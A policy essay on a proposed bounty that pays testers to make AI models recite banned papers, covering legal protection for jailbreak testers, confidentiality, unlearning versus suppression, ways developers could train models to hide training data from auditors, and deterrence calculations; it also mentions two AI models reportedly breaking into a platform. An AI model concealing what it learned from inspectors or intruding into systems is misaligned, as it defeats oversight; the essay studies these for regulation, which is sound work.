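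A developer who appeals should be able to ask for a new test of the preserved model and a new search of its dataset. An appeal could be slow. OpenAI's appeal in Munich was still pending more than eight months after the judgment, and few hunters could afford to wait that long for their money. The programme should pay them when the first panel upholds the report, and recover the reward only if they cheated. An order to retrain the model should wait for the appeal, because retraining after a mistaken finding would cost the developer far more than one wrongly paid reward would cost the programme.

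## Legal protection and rules of conduct for hunters

A hunter who tests a chatbot without permission can lose their account, be sued by the developer and, in rare cases, be prosecuted. Using the programme's test accounts removes most of the risk that the developer will act against the hunter. A journal's publisher can still complain about the copied text, and the developer cannot promise that a prosecutor will not bring charges.

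### Bans and lawsuits in the United States

Account bans are the most common risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of most large developers prohibited jailbreaking. It also reported that public-interest researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing pictures. The suspensions came without warning or refunds and cost him hundreds of dollars.

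Hunters who download an open model don't need an account, but they may still be bound by its licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A datarail law could prompt developers to add similar clauses.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the ban on exceeding access narrowly, holding that a police officer who took money to search a number-plate database had not broken the Act because he was entitled to use the database. A hunter who enters odd prompts through a valid account could make a similar argument, though Longpre and colleagues warn that applying the Act to attacks on AI models is complicated.

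Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. That policy does not bind companies, and it defines such research as looking for security flaws. A psychology paper in a training set is not a security flaw, so a datarail hunter could fall outside the policy.

### The Copyright Office's decision on AI testing

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. In the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption for studying bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too.

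The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing an exemption, and the Librarian adopted its advice in full. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration would have supported one, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. But the Office's reasons for recommending refusal were mostly favorable to hunters.

The Copyright Office found that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. It also doubted that the researchers were breaking section 1201. The law protects a measure only if people normally have to supply information, or apply some process, to gain access to a work. A password meets that test, but a guardrail does not because a nearly endless variety of prompts passes through it. The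 Office added that a system does not seem to process a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt, so the jailbreak does not disable or bypass the safeguard in the legal sense.

The Office took the same view of rate limits and of opening a new account after a ban. Most district courts have held that using a valid login is not circumvention, even without authorisation. Breaking into the login system itself could count as circumvention. The Office said its finding was "not an approval of this conduct", and a court could still rule differently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that testers lack a clear safe harbour and that other anti-hacking laws still apply.

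A paid datarail hunter has two further reasons for caution. First, the Office was considering access to AI software, and nobody had asked it about a filter that stops a model from reciting someone's journal article. Its reasoning probably extends to such a filter, since it said guardrails do not control access to a system's outputs either. Second, a wilful breach of section 1201 for private financial gain can be a crime. The academics had described their research as non-commercial, but a hunter working for a $25,000 reward could not describe the work that way.

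Petitions for new exemptions in the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and the first comments are due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Lawmakers who want to protect datarail hunters should write the protection into the datarail law, where it would not expire every three years and could also cover account bans.

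### Copyright in the passage

A hunter who extracts a paper is copying it. In the United States, copying a few hundred words as evidence and showing them only to investigators is probably fair use. Posting a whole paper online would be much harder to defend. The Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026) reports that the New York Times case against OpenAI has reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide issues without a trial. The ruling is likely to influence dozens of similar cases, but this litigation concerns copying by developers rather than by people who test their models.

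Few publishers would want to sue someone who had caught an AI company using their journals. Hunters can further reduce the risk of a lawsuit by stopping once they have enough text. The programme requires 100 words, so it could tell them to stop at 300 unless staff ask for more.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law requires member states to make it a crime to access a computer system without permission by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Each country has its own version of the offence, so a hunter in Spain who tests a model hosted in Ireland may have to consider both countries' laws.

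The EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining do not clearly cover a freelance hunter who gets a model to reproduce a paper. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and Article 4 covers anyone unless the rights holder has opted out. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a summary of the organisation's requests to the European Commission, says that uncertainty about both articles harms public-interest research. It asks for a mandatory research exception that contracts could not override and that would not exclude commercial partners. Both features would help paid hunters. Until such an exception exists, a separate provision that lets member states permit copying for administrative and judicial proceedings looks like a better basis for a datarail programme.

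The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. UK copyright law has an exception for computer analysis of texts, but it covers only non-commercial research, and hunters who are paid a bounty would find it hard to argue that their work qualifies.

### What a safe harbour can promise

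A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from liability or account bans. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed that developers offer both protections, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher whose account has been banned.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat research that follows its rules as authorised, make no section 1201 claim, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it had wrongly restricted. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take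 responsibility for misuse of the access they granted.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change. A datarail makes this conflict of interest worse, because the developer would be judging someone who had accused it of an offence, so the regulator should decide instead.

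A 2025 follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, added proposals for standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. Sharing reports more widely also matters for copyright, because each additional recipient might object to how a hunter got the text.

Some protection already exists. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although the scope remained ambiguous. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, adding to the one it has offered for ordinary security research since 2022. CyberScoop reports that the new safe harbour covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it suits a datarail better than the Justice Department's policy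 does. But it is a framework for companies to adopt, and a company with banned papers in its dataset has little reason to invite a search.

Many companies give hunters no guidance. Piao and colleagues classed only 17% of the companies they studied as clear about which AI reports they accept. Another 44% did not mention AI reports, and 39% rejected them or had no reporting channel.

Even a generous company can waive only its own claims.

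| What the hunter fears | Can the developer's promise remove it? | Who else could remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An account ban | Yes | Lawmakers, by requiring developers to provide test accounts |
| A lawsuit for breaking the terms of service | Yes | Lawmakers |
| A prosecution for unauthorised access | Mostly, because permission makes the access authorised | Lawmakers or prosecutors |
| A copyright claim from a publisher | No | The publisher, or lawmakers through an exception |
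| A prosecution for possessing illegal images | No | Lawmakers |

GitHub partly protects researchers from third-party claims. It passes on the substance of a report only after the recipient has promised not to take legal action against the researcher, and it reveals the researcher's identity only with written permission. A datarail programme could do the same when it asks publishers to confirm a passage. It could not set this condition for the developer, which has to see the evidence regardless, so protection from the developer's claims has to come from the law.

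### Permission from the state

The last row of the table shows why the UK government stepped in. Making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK, even when done to test whether an AI model can produce them. Developers and charities therefore could not safely check a model before release, even with its owner's permission.

In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to change this. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. These testers could check a model's safeguards against producing abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government left the detailed conditions to a group of experts, who were to work out how to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal material from leaking and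 look after the testers' wellbeing.

Authorisation by law would be useful for a datarail because it can protect a tester from prosecutors and publishers as well as from the developer, and the developer cannot withdraw it when the results are embarrassing. Abuse images are harmful in themselves, which justifies restricting testing for them to a few trusted bodies. Kahneman and Tversky's work is available in libraries, so a datarail law could be less selective and authorise anyone who registers, proves their identity and follows the programme's rules.

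Hunters might still come across illegal material, since a jailbreak that makes a model recite a paper may weaken its other safeguards. In the survey for FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that only one of 12 reporting systems gave guidance on child abuse material. A well-meaning hunter could commit a further offence by sending such an image with a report. The programme should tell hunters to stop, make no copies and contact a named member of staff, who can retrieve what is needed from the account's log.

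### Confidentiality and publication

Companies that pay bounties usually require hunters to keep the flaws they find confidential. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but without permission they may not reveal a jailbreak, even one that the company has fixed, or anything about the models they tested.

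Such secrecy makes sense for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, because others could copy a published jailbreak within minutes and it might work on other companies' models. It would suit a datarail badly, because the public would not learn that a developer had broken the law, and customers would go on using the model. If the agreement had no exception for regulators, even the authorities might not find out.

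The researchers who extracted Harry Potter were free to name the models and publish how much text each had produced once their 90-day notice ended, but a hunter who had signed terms like Anthropic's would have needed the company's consent to do so. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also treat 90 days as the usual period of confidentiality, except for details that would be illegal to release.

A lack of clear rules can also suppress findings. The same researchers report that colleagues who were unsure what they could publish sometimes shared results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. Others chose milder tests to avoid trouble.

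The programme should publish the finding in a datarail report, that a certain model recited a certain paper, but keep the jailbreak confidential until it no longer works on any model still in use. The finding gives an attacker nothing because the paper is already public, whereas the jailbreak might help someone get instructions for a weapon.

An early announcement could damage a developer that turns out to have a good defence, so hunters should stay silent while the developer replies and the panel decides. If the panel has not decided within 180 days of the report, hunters should be free to publish the passage and the name of the model, but not the jailbreak. This limit is twice the customary period because the staff have to trace quotations as well as confirm the result. The law should also cancel any contract term that stops a hunter from reporting a breach to the regulator.

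Hunters may want to stay anonymous, especially if they hope to work for an AI company. Only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allow anonymous reports. A datarail programme has to verify identities, but staff could do so privately and publish findings under pseudonyms.

### Rules of conduct

Protection should depend on rules that a hunter can follow without a lawyer. Hunters should use only their own test accounts and not share the logins, so that staff can trace every prompt to one person. A hunter who uses an AI agent should be responsible for what it does, and the agent should have access only to the test account.

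Software also needs to limit how much each account spends and how many passages it tests. Otherwise an agent stuck in a loop overnight could run up a large bill or slow the service for others. Limiting passages also controls the risk of false accusations. For example, 200 hunters limited to 50 passages each can test at most 10,000 in a round. At OLMo 2's rate, a model trained on all of those passages would still reproduce 50 tokens from about 74 of them, though fewer would reach the required 100 words.

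Hunters must not test a model's persuasive replies on other people, for example by trying a guilt-inducing message on a friend or on strangers in an online forum to show how dangerous the model is. The programme pays for recited text, so such demonstrations are unnecessary. Anyone who wants to measure manipulation should run a study with ethical review and the participants' consent.

If a model produces manipulative scripts or other harmful material during a search, hunters should not save it outside the test account. They should encrypt their working files and delete them when the case ends, while the programme keeps the official record for any appeal. Private information needs faster action, and the template rules from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues require a researcher who exposes someone's data to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. Care is also needed because,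 according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach.

Hunters should lose legal protection if they sell a jailbreak or attack the developer's other systems, but not if they break a rule by accident and report it promptly.

### Distress among hunters

Trying to make a model misbehave can be upsetting work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mental health of people who attack AI models for a living is a neglected workplace safety issue. Like content moderators, these testers read harmful text, but they also have to play someone who wants it. The paper draws coping strategies from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, whose work makes similar demands. The harm to moderators is well documented, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators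 who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Most datarail hunters would have an easier time, because they would spend their days trying to get a model to recite economics papers. The greater risk comes from long role-play jailbreaks and from companion chatbots that try to make a tester feel guilty or threaten self-harm. Freelancers face this without the colleagues or sick pay that an employee might have.

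The programme can reduce hunters' exposure to disturbing material by turning off the filters that block recitation, so that hunters seldom need a jailbreak. It should warn applicants about what they may see and let them leave a round without losing payment for findings they have reported. It should also pay for a few confidential counselling sessions, including for hunters who found nothing. The staff who read the reports need the same support, since they will see the worst material from every hunter.

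## How far a bounty could make developers comply

A developer that wants hunters to find nothing can remove the listed works from its training data. It can also keep the works, train the model not to recite them, and add an output filter in case that training fails. A hunter gets the same refusal or vague paraphrase either way, and cannot tell which approach the developer took. Keeping the works will often be cheaper. It wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because developers already train models not to recite copyrighted books and private details.

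### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Machine unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Retraining the model from scratch without the data guarantees this. Other methods give the same guarantee with fewer resources, for example by splitting the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, but according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) they still require too many for large language models. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the weights until the model gives the desired answers. The survey distinguishes deleting knowledge from suppressing it in the model's behaviour, and calls verification a key challenge.

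Suppressed knowledge often comes back. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes this to "cover layers", parts of the network that mask harmful knowledge without erasing it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which researchers trained an unlearned model on related text and the forgotten knowledge resurfaced. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) questions whether a good score on the standard tests of unlearning means the knowledge is inaccessible.

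The medical experiments of Glarou and Jaggi give a reason for doubt. They tested a filtered model, a filtered model also trained against medical documents, and a filtered model to which they applied a common unlearning method after pre-training. The first column of figures shows how much worse each model, at about a billion weights, was than an unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to medical questions. The second shows how much medical text each needed to catch up with the unfiltered model on medical papers.

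| Treatment | Extra error on medical answers | Retraining needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 1.27 | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtered data, then unlearning | 4.69 | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtered data, with training against medical text | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

The answers from the model with unlearning showed the least knowledge of the three, yet it caught up about 14 times faster than the model trained against medical text. All three models started from filtered data, so the experiment does not directly compare hiding knowledge with removing it. But it shows that a model's wrong answers are a poor guide to how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

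Slow relearning doesn't prove that a dataset is clean, because the model that relearned most slowly had processed the medical documents during training. A developer could train on Kahneman and Tversky's papers in the same way, and its model might then relearn their contents more slowly than an honest competitor's.

### What a state tester would need

A tester should first try the model without its output filter or standing instructions. If it then recites a listed paper, the developer was relying on the filter. If it still refuses, the developer may have trained the refusal into the weights, and the tester needs the base model or permission to retrain a copy. O'Brien and colleagues note that at most several hundred steps of further training have consistently undone safeguards that developers added after the main training.

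The retraining must not itself teach the model the listed material. The tester could briefly train a copy on general psychology texts, after checking that they contain no listed work or quotation from one, and then prompt it with openings from the listed papers. If the copy recites 100 words from one of these papers that were not in the retraining texts, it must have learned them earlier. A better explanation of loss aversion would not prove earlier exposure, since an honestly filtered model could learn to give one from the same texts.

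In *Representational Inertia* (2026), researchers fed internal signals from a model's original version into its unlearned version, and the forbidden knowledge returned. They acknowledge that the original might have supplied it. Using the unlearned model alone, they recovered only part of the difference between the two versions, which suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge. A datarail tester should also retrain a control model on data known to lack the listed works.

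Developers could offer this access voluntarily, but those with something to hide would not. The closest legal parallel is Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model for compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient. The office may also investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models.

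The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can ask for, including source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, with access up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not leave technical constraints in place that materially impede the evaluation, which seems to cover an output filter. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer would not learn which passages inspectors had tried. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

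The regulation's provisions on access do not mention retraining, although an inspector with the weights could do it. A datarail law should expressly authorise retraining. The Commission also cannot use these powers to enforce a ban that the AI Act does not contain. It could investigate a leading model for harmful manipulation, a risk that developers of such models must address, but not because it was trained on a psychology journal. Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July.

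### When filtering is the cheaper course

Suppose that filtering out the listed works costs a developer $5 million, including any loss of quality. Hiding them costs $0.5 million and leaves a 2% chance that the developer is caught and fined. These figures are invented. If F is the fine in millions of dollars, hiding costs 0.5 + 0.02F on average, so filtering is cheaper only if:

5 < 0.5 + 0.02F, which means F > 225

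The fine therefore has to exceed $225 million, or 45 times the cost of obeying the law.

Mistakes make the problem worse. If a developer that filters its data still has a 1% chance of a wrongful penalty, obeying the law costs 5 + 0.01F on average, and the fine has to exceed $450 million. In general, with p as the chance of penalising a developer that hides the works and q as the chance of penalising one that removed them:

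F > (cost of filtering − cost of hiding) / (p − q)

| Chance of penalising a developer that hides | Chance of penalising one that filters | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | $225 million |
| 2% | 1% | $450 million |
| 2% | 2% | No fine is high enough |
| 10% | 0.1% | About $45 million |
| 30% | 0% | $15 million |

If developers who comply are as likely to be fined as those who hide banned material, a higher fine adds the same amount to the expected cost of each choice, and hiding stays $4.5 million cheaper. This could easily happen in a programme that accepted weak evidence, such as a model's good explanation of loss aversion. Strict standards of proof therefore help deterrence as well as fairness, provided they do not let too many guilty developers escape.

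Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine would be $225 million for a developer with annual turnover of $7.5 billion, and $450 million for one with $15 billion. A datarail with the same limit might deter the largest companies. A start-up would face a fine of at most about €15 million, so if its costs were the same, the authorities would have to catch it more than a quarter of the time to deter it.

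A developer could lose more than the fine. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so an order to retrain one could by itself exceed the $225 million threshold. A ban on selling the model during retraining might cost even more. But a wrongful order would do the same damage to an innocent developer, so accuracy is still necessary when remedies are severe.

The calculation also assumes that companies weigh small risks rationally. Some managers would obey the ban simply because it was the law, or because they feared a scandal. Others might ignore a 2% risk, and a start-up that expects to run out of money within a year has little reason to fear a fine it couldn't pay.

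### What the other checks can see

A bounty would be one of several ways to learn what is in a dataset. Most of the others rely on the data itself or the people who handled it, so they would still work if the model had been trained not to reveal its training data.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | Most individual works | Required; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
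| California's AB 2013 | Broad sources, dates and whether the developer cleaned the data | Individual works | In force, but under challenge in court |
| A regulator's demand for data | Potentially the whole dataset | Files the developer withholds | Available in the EU for duties under the AI Act |
| Random samples | Common kinds of content | Rare works | Part of China's standard; no general duty in the EU or California |
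| Search tools | Exact copies in an open dataset | Closed datasets and paraphrases | Voluntary |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the declared data produced the model | Banned works nobody searches for | Experimental; apparently no legal duty |
| Whistleblowers | Decisions, messages and deleted files | Breaches that no insider reports | EU reporting channel open, with legal protection since August 2026 |

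Neither disclosure law was written to expose individual documents. Under the EU template, developers name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers need only describe some private datasets in general terms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary also lists all large public datasets, the names of the developer's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and the collection period. A small economics journal could easily fall outside the top 10%, but a hunter could use the list of datasets to decide which papers to try.

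California's law asks for less detail about sources but includes a question that matters here. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), has 12 items, one of which is whether the developer cleaned or modified its datasets and for what purpose. A developer that claimed to have removed the listed works would be putting that claim on its website. In practice the answers can be very general. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material and data from partners, as Popular AI (2026) describes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

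AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. The AI developer xAI argues that AB 2013 unconstitutionally compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. In a brief supporting the law, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to rules requiring accurate information about commercial products. An American datarail that made developers document their filtering would probably face objections like xAI's, so the ruling will affect its design.

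*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documentation and information, including material that isn't public, to check whether a developer complies with the Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No one appears to have tested whether the office could demand an entire training set.

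The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates deceptive business practices, which might include falsely claiming to have filtered a dataset. In 2021, after accusing the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users, it made the company delete face-recognition models built with their photos, a remedy close to the one a datarail needs.

An inspector with the whole dataset could search for every listed title and for distinctive sentences from each work. That would find rare papers far more reliably than the random sample Skladany proposes. The technology for such searches already exists. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between answers from the institute's OLMo models and their training data, which is public. But no such tool can search a dataset that the developer keeps private.

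A dishonest developer could also hand over a copy of its data with the banned material removed. The regulator could make this harder by requiring developers to submit hashes of their data before training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single letter of the file changes the code. The regulator would therefore notice if a developer later swapped in a different dataset.

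Developers could still submit hashes of a clean dataset and train on another. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check called proof of training data. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector repeats a few stretches to see whether training on the declared data turns one saved copy into the next. Repeating 1% of the run takes roughly 1% of the original computation, which is feasible even for a large model. However, two repeats on the same data can differ slightly, so a single extra paper might change the weights too little to detect. The inspector would also have to see data that the developer regards as a trade secret.

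Insiders can supply internal messages that none of these methods would reveal. In late November 2025, the EU opened a whistleblower channel that lets employees, contractors, shareholders and managers report anonymously (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection for them began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. That protection covers breaches of the AI Act, so a datarail would need to extend it. California lawmakers passed protection in 2025 for employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but a psychology paper in a dataset is very unlikely to count as one.

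### Open-weight and foreign models

Hunters have the best access to models whose weights are public. They can run such a model without the developer's filters, calculate the probability it assigns to any passage and retrain a copy, so the developer has a harder time hiding the works. Hunters should test the original release and submit its hash, since a dishonest hunter could train a copy on a listed paper and then claim to have found the paper in the original.

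Punishment is less certain, because the developer may be a university or a company that earns nothing from the model, and people will keep using the copies they have downloaded. In September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That threat is serious for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, a government could at most order websites and cloud companies in its jurisdiction to stop offering them.

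Skladany thinks foreign developers would probably obey an American datarail to keep their access to American customers. This is plausible for a company with many paying users there. The European AI Act already relies on the same incentive, since it applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems on the European market. But the incentive is weak for a Chinese laboratory that gives its model weights away, and an inspector could not easily examine its dataset in Beijing. Skladany also hopes for a treaty, and points to the limits on gene editing and nuclear proliferation. Compliance would be harder to check than under a nuclear treaty, where inspectors can look for large buildings and measure radioactive material, because a developer can store a forbidden dataset on a few disks.

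A law could instead put duties on local companies that build on foreign models. AB 2013 already treats anyone who substantially modifies an AI system for public use as a developer, and according to Popular AI it has no general exemption for open-weight releases. An American company that adapts a Chinese model cannot know everything the original developer trained it on, so fining the company for an undiscovered breach would be unfair. Once a bounty had exposed the breach, the law could give such companies a deadline to switch to another model. In this case, publishing the finding might achieve more than fining the foreign developer, which would never pay.

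### Why a bounty could help, and how it could backfire

The best argument for a bounty is that it needs only test accounts from the developer, and not even those for open-weight models. Summaries, samples and documents all depend on the developer's honesty. If a company declares that it removed every listed work and its model then reproduces 300 words that appear only in one of them, the declaration is wrong. The company may have lied, or its filter may have missed a copy, but either way the regulator has a specific paper to look for.

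Regulators need such leads. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can now complain to the AI Office. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the complaint must concern a system that the office supervises directly, which mainly means a product made by the company that developed the underlying model. If a datarail had a similar complaints process, a recited passage would give the regulator good reason to consider the developer's written answers insufficient and demand the dataset.

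Using reports as leads would also improve deterrence. Suppose hunters produce a credible lead against 20% of the developers that hide listed works, and inspectors with access to the data confirm half of those leads, so the chance of punishment is 10%. If the inspectors' checks also mean that only one in 1,000 innocent developers is wrongly fined, a fine of about $45 million is enough. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. The improvement comes mostly from the inspectors, although they would have less idea where to look without the hunters.

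The main argument against a bounty is that it rewards developers for hiding the material better. They can learn from the rules what hunters will try, run the same searches before release, and train the model until it recites nothing. Suppose spending another $1 million on this halves the chance of being caught, from 2% to 1%. The extra spending is worthwhile whenever the fine is above $100 million. Hiding would then cost $1.5 million plus 1% of the fine, so the fine needed to make filtering cheaper would rise from $225 million to $350 million. If innocent developers also face a 1% chance of punishment, no fine can make filtering cheaper than hiding.

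Hiding the material better would also defeat the purpose of the ban. A developer could train its model to stop reciting the papers but keep whatever else it had learned from them, including anything that made it more manipulative. Users would be no safer, and investigators would have lost their best evidence. If the bounty were the only test, the developer might even believe it had complied.

Random inspections of the data would weaken this incentive, because training a model not to reveal the listed works does not remove them from its training data. If the regulator inspected one developer in ten each year and found the works in 80% of the inspected datasets that contained them, a developer that had used them would have an 8% chance of being caught each year, however little its model revealed. A fine above about $56 million would then make filtering cheaper, assuming that inspectors accused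 no innocent developers. The regulator should choose these developers at random and use hunters' reports to order additional inspections. If it inspected only after a successful report, a developer could avoid inspection by training its model not to reveal the works.
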